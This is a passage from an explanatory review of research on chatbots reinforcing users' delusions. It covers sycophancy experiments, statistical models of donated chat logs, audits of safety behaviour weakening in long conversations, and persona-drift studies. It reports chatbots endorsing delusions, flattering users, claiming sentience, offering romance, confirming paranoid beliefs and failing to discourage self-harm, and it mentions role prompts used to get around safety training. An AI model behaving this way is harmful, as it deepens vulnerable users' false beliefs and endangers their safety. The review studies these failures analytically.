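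People's beliefs about their own conduct can also shift. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 people and found that a single interaction with a sycophantic chatbot about an interpersonal conflict made participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), an earlier version of this work, the effect on feeling right was larger among people with more favorable attitudes toward AI. According to Iyer, the researchers think the sycophantic replies had these effects partly because they were less likely to mention the other person or that person's perspective.

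### Three weeks of agreement

Each of these experiments measured the effect of one short session. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Every other day, participants discussed topics such as relationships, careers and habits with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, while a control group used none. If the effect of agreement accumulated, the sycophantic group should have become steadily more certain of their views.

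Certainty stayed flat or fell slightly over the three-week study. People with the sycophantic chatbot were more certain than those with the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than those with the neutral one. Their intellectual humility was no lower than in the neutral group. Unlike participants in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, who had only one conversation, they didn't come to rate themselves more favorably compared with the average person. In a separate study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues also found that people who had one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot didn't blame the other person in a conflict more than people who had talked to a neutral one, which is in tension with the results of Cheng and colleagues.

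Participants felt increasingly understood by the chatbot over time, and this feeling grew fastest in the sycophantic group. No other session measure rose. The sycophantic group was also slightly less satisfied with real-world social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 on a 7-point scale), though it spent no less time with other people.

This is the best available evidence on whether agreement keeps raising confidence over weeks, and it counts against that idea for ordinary users with ordinary problems. But the chatbots kept no memory between conversations, so no shared story could carry over. Participants also discussed personal dilemmas, which rarely have a right answer, rather than theories that more "evidence" could seem to confirm. The average could also hide large changes in a few people. If 1 in 500 users were vulnerable, a group of several hundred people using sycophantic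 chatbots would include only one or two of them, too few to noticeably affect the average.

None of these experiments induced or tried to induce a delusion. Participants became a few points more certain of their views on gun control, misjudged some faces or failed to guess a rule about even numbers. Deliberately inducing a delusion would be unethical because psychosis can lead to hospitalization, suicide or violence, and nobody knows who would recover. Experiments that create false beliefs usually end by telling participants the truth, but this wouldn't be a safeguard here because delusions don't yield to correction. A safer trial could give people who already use chatbots heavily a less agreeable one. Evidence about people who became delusional has to come mainly from records of past conversations, such as the chat logs that Mehta and colleagues analyzed.

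## What real chat logs show about who influences whom

The third premise is that users and chatbots strengthen each other's beliefs in real conversations. The most relevant conversations are those in which someone spent months on an idea that took over their life. Researchers have studied these through chat histories that users or their families donated.

### Nineteen donated chat histories

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected the logs of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. Some answered a survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Others came through the Human Line Project, a nonprofit community for people whom AI has harmed emotionally. Some were referred by journalists who had investigated the events in their logs. One user died by suicide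 while messaging the chatbot. Where the logs record the model, it was mostly GPT-4o.

The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, and the longest had 5,067. One participant's log makes up 31% of the messages, and the two largest logs together make up 48%, while each of the five smallest logs is a single conversation. Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no sign of delusions, so the collection has no comparison group, such as heavy users whose odd ideas did not grow into delusions.

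Moore and colleagues had too many messages to label by hand, so they used Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model. They defined 28 categories, including flattery, romantic interest, claims that the chatbot is sentient, and endorsement of a delusion. Gemini scored how well each message fit each category from 0 to 10, using the three previous messages as context. In most categories, a score of 7 or more counted as a match. The researchers then rated 560 messages themselves, 20 per category, and Gemini agreed with the majority of three raters 78% of the time.

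By these labels, 28.6% of the chatbots' messages endorsed a delusion, compared with 15.3% of the users'. About 65% of the chatbots' messages affirmed or encouraged the user, and 37.5% attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation. The chatbots' higher rate of delusional messages doesn't show that they introduced the delusions, because a chatbot that only continued delusions its users had introduced, but took longer to drop them, would also have a higher rate.

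In some chat logs the user introduced the idea, and in others the chatbot did. *AI’s ‘Delusional Spirals’ (and What to Do About Them)* (2026), an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, describes a pattern in which a person presents an unusual idea and the chatbot affirms it. One participant, who pasted in a large amount of text about AI consciousness, fits this pattern well. But another came to believe they had invented a way to see the future because a chatbot had explained some physics wrongly, and decided to notify space agencies. A third asked for mind-blowing insights, and the chatbot produced a "Stillness Wave Theory" that the two then developed together.

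### Which messages came before longer conversations

Moore and colleagues also counted how many messages remained in a conversation after each kind of message. They compared messages in a category with messages outside it at the same relative position, such as halfway through a conversation. When either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. Conversations also continued longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient, overstated its abilities or attributed grand significance to the user.

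This comparison can't show that such messages prolonged the conversations. At any given fraction of the way through a conversation, the number of messages left depends only on the total length. Halfway through, a conversation of 1,000 messages has 500 left and one of 20 has 10. The analysis therefore mainly measures whether a kind of message is more common in long conversations. Romance may keep people talking, or it may need a long conversation to develop, and Moore and colleagues allow for both.

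A second analysis found that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as average to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. The average covers all the logs, including conversations about work or cooking, so conversations that were romantic from the start would raise both figures even if neither party was responding to the other's latest message. To estimate influence, researchers need to predict each message from what both parties wrote before it.

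### A model of impulses that fade

Mehta and colleagues did this with 390,447 of the messages, using only a yes-or-no label for whether each one endorsed a delusion. Their model tracks the four pathways introduced earlier (reinforcement, mirroring, entrenchment and self-consistency) by keeping a running total, z, for each. The model works in three steps.

1. A delusional message adds an impulse of 1 to the total of each pathway that starts from its author. A delusional reply from the chatbot therefore adds 1 to reinforcement and 1 to self-consistency.
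2. Each time the receiving party takes a turn, the total shrinks by a fixed proportion, which depends on the decay rate λ (lambda).
3. A coefficient β converts what remains into a change in the log-odds that the receiving party's message endorses a delusion. This β has nothing to do with the β in the training formula discussed earlier.

The first two steps amount to one equation, in which u is the number of delusional messages since the receiving party's previous turn:

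new z = e^(−λ) × (old z + u)

For a user's message, the third step is:

log-odds of endorsing a delusion = α + β × z (from the chatbot's messages) + β × z (from the user's own messages)

Each pathway has its own β and λ, and α is the baseline before anyone has written anything delusional. An equation of the same form covers the chatbot's messages. All totals reset to zero when a new conversation begins.

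Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.25. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which is −1.39 in this case and 0 for a probability of 50%. Working in log-odds lets a model add up influences without producing a probability above 100%. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by 2.72, but the effect on the probability depends on the starting point, with a 5% chance rising to about 13% and a 50% chance to 73%.

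### Does the chatbot's side help to predict the user's?

If influence ran only from user to chatbot, the chatbot's messages would not help predict what the user wrote next. Mehta and colleagues therefore fitted a second model without the chatbot-to-user pathway and compared how well the two models explained the labels.

Log-likelihood measures fit and is closer to zero when a model assigns higher probabilities to what actually happened. It was −128,698.67 for the full model and −130,192.91 for the reduced one, and twice the difference is 2,988.49. If the full model's three extra parameters were useless, a value above about 16 would occur by chance only once in a thousand tries. The chatbots' messages clearly helped predict what users would write next.

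The number is so large partly because there are so many messages. The improvement averages about 0.008 for each of the 180,921 messages that users wrote. This means the full model gave the users' actual labels a probability that was, on average, less than 1% higher in relative terms. Most of these messages contained nothing delusional and were probably easy to predict either way, so the gain may be larger for the minority with delusional content. The test establishes that a link exists, and the estimates of β and λ measure its strength.

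### One message's influence, worked by hand

The table shows the average estimates for the 19 participants. The half-life (0.693/λ) is the number of the receiving party's turns it takes for a message to lose half its influence. The fifth column is calculated from β and λ, and the last column shows the average influence that had built up along each pathway by the time of each message.

| Pathway | β | λ | Half-life (turns) | Effect on the next message (log-odds) | Average accumulated influence (log-odds) |
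|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot (mirroring) | 5.68 | 1.51 | 0.46 | 1.25 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user (reinforcement) | 1.25 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Chatbot to itself (self-consistency) | 1.25 | 0.27 | 2.52 | 0.95 | 1.09 |
| User to self (entrenchment) | 1.01 | 0.29 | 2.40 | 0.76 | 0.39 |

The influence shrinks once before the chatbot's next reply, so its effect is always smaller than the nearly 300-fold increase in odds that the figure of 5.68 would imply on its own.

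Suppose the man with the prime numbers writes the first message in the chat that Gemini labels delusional. The factor e^(−1.51) is 0.22, so his message adds 5.68 × 0.22 = 1.25 to the log-odds that the chatbot's next reply endorses a delusion. It adds 1.25 × 0.22 = 0.28 for the second reply and 0.06 for the third. An average chatbot in the sample starts from log-odds of −2.57, or a 7% chance. The man's message raises that chance to 21% for the first reply and 9% for the second, and by the third it is almost back to 7%.

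If the first reply does endorse his delusion, it adds 0.95 to the log-odds that the chatbot's next reply will endorse one too, then 0.73, 0.56, 0.42 and 0.32 for the four replies after that. Without any other influence, the chatbot's chance of endorsing a delusion would be 17% in the next reply and still nearly 10% in the fifth. The first reply also raises the man's chance of expressing a delusion from a baseline of 5% to 8% in his next message and 6% in the one after, before it returns to 5% in the third.

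The accumulated figures also depend on how often each party writes something delusional. One delusional message from a user adds about 1.6 to the log-odds of a delusional reply, summed over all later replies. Since 15.3% of users' messages were delusional, the average is about 0.25, close to the 0.24 in the table. One delusional reply adds about 4.0 to the chatbot's own later replies, summed in the same way, and 28.6% of replies were delusional, so the average is about 1.15, close to 1.09. Mirroring therefore has the smallest average despite having the largest β. In more than a quarter of the chatbots' messages, the influence of their own earlier replies multiplied the odds of a delusional message by at least 7.4. The other pathways had that strong an influence in 3% of messages or fewer.

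Mehta and colleagues conclude that users set off sharp, brief rises in delusional content and that the chatbot then acts as a "flywheel" that maintains them. The half-life of 2.52 turns describes only how quickly a reply stops helping to predict new ones. It doesn't measure the chatbot's memory, since a reply from fifty turns ago is usually still in the context.

### Prediction is not causation

The comparison of the two models is based on a method that the economist Clive Granger proposed in 1969. In his technical sense, one series "causes" another if its past helps to predict the other's future beyond what the other's own past can do. A falling barometer, for example, helps to predict a storm but doesn't cause it. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that Granger's condition is necessary but not sufficient for real causation. They argue that, without an experiment, evidence on the order of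 events is better than a correlation that ignores it. In the paper, they nevertheless describe their results as the first quantitative evidence that such conversations "can form feedback loops". In their online summary, they call the results "consistent with feedback loops", which better describes what the method can establish.

The problem is worse for pathways that lead to the user's messages than for those that lead to the chatbot's. A chatbot usually replies within seconds and works only from the context, so little besides the text can affect its reply. Before the user's next message, however, the user may go a night without sleep, stop taking medication or read an article about conscious machines. The model measures time in turns rather than hours, so it treats a ten-second pause the same as a ten-day one. If a user is becoming manic, as in the earlier example, the chatbot's replies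 might help predict the next message simply because they reflect how ill the user is.

Even without illness, the subject of a conversation can create a link between the user's delusional messages and the chatbot's. The statistical model gives each participant a baseline, but not each conversation. Suppose half of a person's messages are in conversations about a pet theory, where 40% of each party's messages are delusional, and half are in conversations about recipes, where 2% are. Suppose also that neither party influences the other. The user's next message is still delusional 38% of the time after a delusional reply and 16% of the time after any other reply, because delusional replies are more likely in conversations about the theory.

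Taking the user's own messages into account helps only partly. If the user's previous message was not delusional, the figures in this example are still 37% and 12%. A longer record of the user's messages would reveal the subject more reliably and shrink the gap. The entrenchment pathway provides such a record, but it halves the weight of each message about every 2.4 turns. Some of the estimated reinforcement and self-consistency could therefore come from the subject of the conversation. A separate baseline for each conversation would address this, but it might also hide real influence, because a chatbot that talked someone into a delusion would raise that conversation's baseline.

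Researchers could test the two pathways that end in the chatbot without putting anyone at risk, by replaying a log with one earlier reply rewritten and checking whether the next reply changes. DelusionEval, the replay test described earlier, came close to this by having newer models continue old conversations. Replaying logs can't test the two pathways that end in the user, including reinforcement. This is a problem for the third premise, because hardly anyone doubts that a user's messages affect a chatbot's replies, and the open question is how the replies affect the user.

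### Who the nineteen were

All 19 participants or their families had reported harm, and they had volunteered their logs or agreed to share them. Without a comparison group, we can't tell whether reinforcement is unusually strong in people who come to harm, which would mean the estimates overstate it for everyone else, or just as strong in heavy users who never become deluded, which would mean it doesn't explain who gets hurt. Mehta and colleagues reply that a tiny proportion of chatbot users can still be hundreds of thousands of people, which is a good reason to study them but doesn't make the estimates apply more widely.

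Moore and colleagues report that journalists corroborated events in some of the logs, and that interviews with many of the participants matched what they had written. But the researchers have no diagnoses for the users, and some users may not have shared all their conversations.

Nineteen people are too few to measure how much influence varies from person to person. Chatbots' estimated influence on users varied less between participants than users' influence on chatbots did, which surprised Mehta and colleagues. Dohnány and colleagues expect susceptibility to vary widely, so this result might count against their account. But the participants were selected for having been harmed, so most of them may be susceptible.

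### What a label can miss

Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that the labels describe words, not beliefs, and that their model treats every label as correct. Random labeling mistakes usually make a link look weaker than it is, but they can make the chatbot's influence on the user look stronger. In his fifth message, the man with the prime numbers asks, "Should I keep it secret?" Suppose he is already convinced, but Gemini labels the message as not delusional. The chatbot mirrors his conviction, and Gemini labels its reply delusional. His next message is delusional too, and the model attributes this to the reply, even though the reply only mirrored a conviction he already had. This error could happen more often with chatbots that are better at mirroring.

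Mistakes of this kind are probably common. Mehta and colleagues report that the human majority agreed with Gemini on 75% of the chatbot messages and 67% of the user messages it had labeled delusional. These percentages match the check by Moore and colleagues, which covered only 20 messages of each kind, so the figure for users would be 8 of the 12 messages that Gemini labeled delusional.

The labels also have only two values, so a reply that disputes a delusion and a reply on an unrelated topic both count as "no". The model therefore can't estimate whether disagreement weakens a user's belief, and Mehta and colleagues list this as future work.

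### Can the labeling itself link neighboring messages?

Gemini saw the three preceding messages along with each message it labeled. Its instructions were to base the label on the message itself and use the earlier ones only to clarify its meaning. This context helps with a message such as "Yes, exactly, keep going", whose meaning depends on whether it follows a reply about cosmic destiny or one about tax forms. But it also means that the wording of one message can affect the label on the next, which would appear in the model as influence between the two parties.

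Gemini could see the three messages before the one it was labeling. If users and chatbots take turns, the three before a user's message are two replies and one earlier message from the user, so any link that labeling created would be concentrated in the first turn or two. The influences of users and chatbots on each other, with half-lives of 0.46 and 0.81 turns, are concentrated there too. Self-consistency and entrenchment last longer than three messages, so the labeling is less likely to explain them.

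A small labeling bias could explain the measured effect. For an average user, a delusional reply raises the chance of a delusional message from about 5% to 8%. Gemini would produce the same rise if it wrongly labeled 3 more of every 100 user messages as delusional after such replies. This is possible because a third of the delusional labels on users' messages are in doubt, but nothing in the published results shows that it happened.

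Comparing Gemini with human raters wouldn't show how much the preceding messages affect its labels, because the raters also saw the three preceding messages. A better test would be to label a sample of messages twice, once with the real preceding messages and once with three from a different conversation, and see how often the label changed. Outsiders couldn't easily do this, since Mehta and colleagues plan to release the labels without the text to protect participants' privacy. Their list of limitations includes labeling mistakes but not this link between neighboring labels.

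### Escalation or persistence

Even if every estimate were causal, it would still be unclear whether they describe escalation or only persistence. Each pathway has a ceiling, as in the earlier stacking example. If a chatbot endorsed delusions in every reply, its accumulated influence would level off at about 0.92 on the user and 4.03 on itself. If a user endorsed delusions in every message, their influence would level off at about 1.61 on the chatbot and 3.00 on themselves.

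These ceilings allow a rough calculation of where an average pair would end up. If both parties start by writing only delusional messages, the user's log-odds are −2.98 + 0.92 + 3.00 = 0.94, a 72% chance that the next message is delusional. The chatbot's are −2.57 + 1.61 + 4.03 = 3.07, or 96%. Because both chances are below 100%, some messages will not be delusional, which lowers the accumulated influence and so lowers the chances again. Repeating the calculation brings the user down to about 6% and the chatbot to about 12%, not far above their baselines of 5% and 7%. For the average pair, the estimates therefore imply that spells of delusional talk outlast their causes but then die down.

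Some pairs may behave differently because chatbots' baselines varied between participants. About one participant in six should have a chatbot whose baseline is at least one standard deviation above average. For such a pair, with everything else average, the same calculation leads to delusions in about 89% of the chatbot's messages and 15% of the user's. If the chatbot had no influence on the user, the user's share would be about 6%. The apparent escalation isn't mutual, because the chatbot's own earlier replies are enough to raise its share to over 80% even if the user's messages had no effect on it. The exact percentages matter less than the contrast between the two cases, since the calculation uses average rates in place of individual messages and a high baseline may only mean that someone talked about their theory more often.

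Mehta and colleagues also measured how long each kind of influence stayed high once it had risen. They could still detect the elevated influence 17 replies later for self-consistency and 4 replies later for mirroring. They could detect it for 10 of the user's messages for entrenchment and 9 for reinforcement.

Both analyses would miss some kinds of escalation. The model assumes that a message has the same effect at the start of a conversation as it does 3,000 messages later, so it would not detect a user's trust in the chatbot growing every week. The messages "I may be the first to see this" and "They will kill me for knowing this" could get the same label, although a clinician would regard a change from the first to the second as a serious deterioration.

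### A million and a half conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from a single week in December 2025, so its evidence doesn't depend on people who reported harm. Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, Claude models read and rated the conversations and summarized groups of similar ones. One rating measured "reality distortion potential", the risk that a conversation would give the user false beliefs about the world. A conversation counted as severe if, for example, Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information.

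Severe cases made up 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. In 0.048% of conversations, users showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief, for instance by thanking Claude for opening their eyes or by acting on the belief. Most of these users expressed no regret. Sharma and colleagues consider their estimates of actual harm a lower bound, because people often act on a belief without mentioning it later.

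Sharma and colleagues examined 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion to see how they developed. Most often, Claude validated what the user already believed, and it rarely invented anything outright. Users typically asked for confirmation, received it and built on it, and few tested their beliefs against reality. In one group of conversations, suspicions of being watched grew into accounts of coordinated stalking by relatives, colleagues and intelligence agencies. Users asked "am I crazy?" and Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED".

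In most of the groups involving beliefs about the world, the distortion escalated, either spreading to more beliefs or moving further from reality. But when users relied on Claude for moral verdicts, or for decisions and ready-made messages to other people, the most common pattern was stable. If Claude had tended to describe any long, troubling conversation as escalating, it should have described the other two kinds that way too.

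This is closer to the third premise than anything in the 19 logs, because it describes both halves of the loop and growth in the content of the belief, among people who had not come forward about harm. But it is weaker evidence in other respects. The finding of escalation comes from a model's reading of model-written summaries, which Sharma and colleagues noticed were not always faithful to the conversations. They didn't estimate how much one message influenced the next, so they couldn't distinguish a user whose suspicions would have grown anyway from one whom Claude encouraged. They also looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell whether someone whose suspicions grew in one conversation came back later with the same story.

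## Why safety behavior weakens in long conversations

The chat-log estimates by Mehta and colleagues can't show whether chatbots go along with delusions more readily as a conversation continues. If they do, that makes the fourth premise more plausible, which is that the combined effect of user and chatbot grows or at least doesn't fade. In the small model of belief strength, a slight change would be enough to stop the fading. When a = 0.6, b = 0.2, d = 0.5 and e = 0.8, the user's belief slowly fades. If self-consistency (d) rises to 0.6 partway through, the belief holds steady, and at any higher value it grows.

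In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the safety training could degrade as a conversation grew longer. OpenAI can see conversations that outsiders can't, but it didn't specify in the statement how large the change is or what causes it.

### What audits find from turn to turn

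The most direct measurement comes from DelusionEval, in which newer models continue real delusional conversations. Moore and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 excerpts of about 20 messages, then added up to 400 earlier messages from the same conversation. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of its replies to the excerpts alone, and in 41.1% when it also had 350 earlier messages. With more history, it also wrote delusional replies more often and discouraged violence less often. The two percentages come from somewhat different excerpts, because only long conversations have 350 earlier messages to add.

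The audit *LLM Spirals of Delusion* followed 56 conversations of 20 turns each. The language model Kimi K2 played the user, using 14 opening messages on subjects such as UFOs, weather control and delusions of grandeur, and two research assistants rated every reply. GPT-4o and GPT-5, both used through ChatGPT, referred users to outside help about equally often overall, but at different points in the conversation, which a single average per conversation does not show. GPT-4o's referrals started high and peaked at the fourth turn. But the two raters' scores for individual turns correlated at only 0.41, so the turn-by-turn patterns are noisy.

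The same audit raises a problem for nearly all such measurements, including DelusionEval, because researchers usually test models through the developer interface (API) while most people use an app. GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API as in ChatGPT, where it referred users to help 40 times as often. GPT-5 showed a smaller difference in the other direction. When the auditors retested the same API model two months later, its behavior had reversed. A decline measured over a long conversation may therefore not occur in the app, or in the same app a few months later.

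In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, written as if sent one a day. The fictional user is stressed, isolated and short of sleep, and progresses from mildly odd experiences to psychotic ideas that involve the chatbot. Four trained psychology students rated whether each reply treated the messages as possible signs of mental illness (labeled "clinical framing" in the table).

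| Models | First day of clinical framing | Days on which the model advised using chatbots less or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 | 3 to 6 | 23 to 28 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant and Thinking | 7 and 14 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 3, Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Haiku 3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21 to 26 | 0 to 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | Never | 0 |

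Eleven of the 15 models became more cautious as the conversation went on, but the user also became more obviously ill with each message, so the script can't separate the effect of length from that of clearer symptoms. Safety behavior did weaken in some models. Claude Opus 3 and DeepSeek-V3 suggested professional help on the third day and never again, and Opus 3 went back and forth between clinical and ordinary replies. The four models in the last row grew more emotionally supportive as the user got worse, but never treated the messages as signs of illness. Claude Opus 4.1 ended the conversation instead of answering the last message, using a feature that Anthropic introduced for the model's welfare, not the user's. Each model had only one conversation, so a second run might have produced different dates.

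### Four explanations

Researchers have proposed several reasons why a chatbot's safety behavior might weaken in long conversations. They can all be true at once, but they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What should follow |
|---|---|
| The developer's instructions become a small share of the context | Any long text weakens safety behavior, and repeating the instructions restores it |
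| Safety training and testing use mostly short exchanges | Long conversations of every kind cause trouble, less so for models trained on long ones |
| The model continues the pattern of its own earlier replies | A long conversation full of careful replies stays careful |
| The model drifts away from its assistant character | The subject matters more than the length, and holding the model's internal state in place prevents the change |

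Suppose the developer's instructions are 500 words long and each message adds 250. The instructions make up two thirds of the context when the user sends the first message and about 2% after 100 messages. Models don't weigh all words equally, so a smaller share doesn't have to mean less influence. But some evidence suggests that the influence does shrink, at least for instructions that assign a character. Lu and colleagues (whose own study is discussed below) cite work in which models lost an assigned character within a few turns as they gave less weight to the instructions describing it.

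The shrinking share does not fully explain the weakening, because a real conversation can change a model's behavior more than meaningless text of the same length. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CONTEXTECHO* with recorded coding sessions, some thousands of steps long. At various points they paused a session, asked the model an unrelated question such as which programming language it liked best, and then discarded the answer so that it couldn't affect the session. In a new chat, a model typically replies that it has no preferences, but after a long session it might pick Python and explain why. Another model scored each answer from 0 (out of character) to 3 (fully assistant-like). In 17 of 23 models, the average score was at least 0.30 points lower after real sessions than after filler text of the same length and structure.

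Ding and colleagues also reversed the change by inserting an exchange of about 78 tokens (the word pieces that models read). It reminded the model that it was an AI assistant without preferences and demonstrated a brief answer. Scores rose to near the maximum on almost all the models. This recovery may not show that instructions fade, because the reminder nearly dictated the answers that the scoring rewarded. On tests of strict output formats, an inserted exchange that didn't mention the model's character worked just as well. The evidence for fading is therefore fair for assigned characters and weak for safety behavior.

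Sterna and colleagues report the criticism that developers often train and test safeguards on isolated messages, for example by grading a single reply to a single crisis message. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* cites a legal filing in which plaintiffs suing OpenAI use the company's own documentation to argue that it tested GPT-5 inadequately for this kind of harmful behavior, though the plaintiffs have an interest in making that claim. Long conversations are also rare. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) note that a dialogue of just over 100 rounds is longer than 99.99% of the conversations in WildChat.

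Testing has begun to change. Moore and colleagues credit Anthropic's *Protecting the wellbeing of our users* (December 2025) with the term "prefilling" for the method behind DelusionEval. But a gap in testing explains why developers might miss a weakness; it doesn't explain why the weakness exists. To show that training on short conversations causes it, researchers would need to train two otherwise identical models, one of them on long conversations, and compare them at message 500. Without that comparison, the training explanation is plausible but almost untested.

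Mehta and colleagues estimated that self-consistency, the effect of the model's earlier replies on its later ones, had the largest accumulated influence of the four pathways, although part of it may have come from the subject of the conversation. DelusionEval can be used to check whether earlier replies account for the effect of added context. Moore and colleagues fitted an equation that predicts how often GPT-5.4 shows a behavior from the number of added messages and the share of the chatbot's earlier replies that already showed it.

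The number of messages still mattered after accounting for the model's earlier pattern of replies, which suggests that the model was not simply continuing that pattern. Every 100 added messages raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points and of romantic or other relationship-building ones by about 6, and lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about 4. The number of messages had no clear effect on sycophancy or on helping with harmful plans.

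So earlier replies don't explain everything. But the equation counts only one behavior at a time, and only in the chatbot's messages. Another 100 messages also add more of the user's theory, more invented names and more affectionate language, any of which could affect the reply without being counted as that behavior.

In a comparison by Ding and colleagues, most of the models were continuing a coding session that a Claude model had written, and many still took on its manner. Shuffled sessions and sessions about unrelated work had similar effects. The models seem to pick up a general way of writing from the conversation so far, whoever wrote it. The study is good evidence for this carryover of style, but because it used coding sessions, it is only weak evidence about whether models come to agree with a user's delusion.

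**Persona drift** is a model's gradual movement away from the assistant character during a conversation. It has the most detailed evidence of the four explanations, because researchers have looked for it inside the models as well as in their replies.

### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis* (January 2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues studied three models whose internal workings are open to researchers: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. When replies share a trait, such as a sarcastic tone, their activations tend to be shifted in the same direction relative to those of other replies. Lu and colleagues looked for the direction that separates the assistant from other characters the models can play.

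1. They drew up 275 roles, including consultant, reviewer, ghost and oracle, and wrote five sets of instructions for each. The model answered the same 240 questions under each set, which gave 1,200 answers per role.
2. Another model judged whether each answer was really in character. Lu and colleagues dropped those that weren't and averaged the activations of the rest, which gave one list of numbers per role.
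3. They also averaged the activations of the model's ordinary answers as an assistant.
4. They subtracted the average of the role lists from the assistant's list. The result is a direction they call the Assistant Axis.

A reply's position along this axis measures how assistant-like the model's state is while it writes. To check that the axis wasn't an artifact of the subtraction, Lu and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the roles differed most. It pointed much the same way in all three models, with consultants and evaluators toward one end and characters such as ghosts and bards toward the other.

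The researchers then pushed the models along the axis by adding its direction to their activations. When pushed away from the assistant end, Qwen invented a human life for itself, including a birthplace in São Paulo. With a stronger push, models often wrote in a mystical, theatrical style. That style resembles the talk of awakening and cosmic purpose in many reported spirals, although the experiment can't show that the real conversations had the same cause.

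#### Which conversations cause drift

To test whether models move along the axis on their own, Lu and colleagues simulated conversations in four domains: coding, writing, therapy-like talk, and philosophical discussion of AI. For each domain, they invented five users with 20 topics each, for a total of 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. They used Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 to play the users, to limit the effect of any one model's quirks.

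All three models stayed close to the assistant end during coding and writing. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations they drifted well away from it, whichever model played the user. Typical causes were messages in which the user disclosed emotional vulnerability, asked what it was like to be the model, or accused it of hiding behind its training. Requests for checklists, explanations and edits kept the models near the assistant end.

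The models received no developer instructions in these conversations, so the drift can't have come from instructions shrinking as a share of the context. The topic also made a large difference within only fifteen turns, which would take about an hour. This fits an explanation based on content better than one based on length.

To test whether drift makes replies more harmful, Lu and colleagues put Qwen into 2,750 starting states by assigning it a role and asking an unrelated question, then followed up with harmful requests. Across the models, the correlation between distance from the assistant end and the rate of harmful replies was 0.39 to 0.52, so distance accounts for roughly 15 to 27% of the variation. Harmful replies were very rare near the assistant end. Farther away, the rate depended on the character, with a demon complying more often than an angel at a similar distance.

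#### Holding the model in place

The strongest evidence comes from an intervention called activation capping. Whenever the model's position on the axis falls below a set floor, the researchers move it back up to the floor and leave everything else unchanged. In symbols, the new activations are

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where h is the list of activations, v is the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along it and τ is the floor. If the floor is 5 and the position is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2 units of the axis and the position returns to 5 (taking v to have length 1). If the position is 8, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. Lu and colleagues set the floor close to the position of a typical assistant reply.

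Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on requests that used a role to get around safety training, without lowering scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence. It also changed Qwen's replies in a conversation where a simulated user came to believe that the model was conscious. Without capping, Qwen hedged at first, but after the user objected and mentioned that relatives were worried, it eventually replied, "You're touching the edges of something real". Given the same messages with capping, Qwen answered more cautiously and steered the user toward healthier behavior.

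The researchers changed the model's state and the replies changed with it, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. But the delusion result comes from one conversation with a simulated user, whose messages stayed the same even after the replies improved. The three models are much smaller than those in current products and didn't use the step-by-step reasoning that many newer models do. Of the four explanations, persona drift has the best evidence as a cause of bad replies, but the evidence that real users' conversations produce it is weaker.

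### Drift that starts early

Lu and colleagues report that coding keeps a model in its assistant character, but Ding and colleagues found drift in coding sessions. The two groups probably measured different things. Lu and colleagues recorded internal activations during simulated chats, while Ding and colleagues scored how willingly a model expressed personal preferences after a real session. Ding and colleagues also adjusted a model's activations along one axis, but this did not reproduce their behavioral score. A model that more readily expresses preferences, such as liking Python, is not necessarily more likely to endorse a delusion.

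In 57 sessions from 29 donors, Ding and colleagues found that the shift was already present at the first of ten checkpoints and then declined slightly. If the shift accumulated with conversation length, it would have kept growing.

Summaries didn't undo the drift either. When a session becomes too long to fit in the context, coding tools replace much of it with a summary, which is called compaction. Over 169 compactions, the drift score changed by an average of −0.03, within the 0.08 margin that the researchers had decided in advance to treat as no change. If the same held for a companion chatbot, a user's story could persist after the messages that built it were gone. However, nobody in this study was deluded, and a summary of a coding task is a different kind of text from a summary of a romantic relationship.

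The measured size of the drift depends heavily on which model scores it. Five judges disagreed about whether the average across the 57 sessions was above or below zero, although they agreed about which models drifted more. In a later extension, from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored +1.20 on the primary measure, GPT-6 scored near zero, and Claude Fable 5.1 fell in between. Drift therefore persists in some newer models but not all.

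### Where conversations settle

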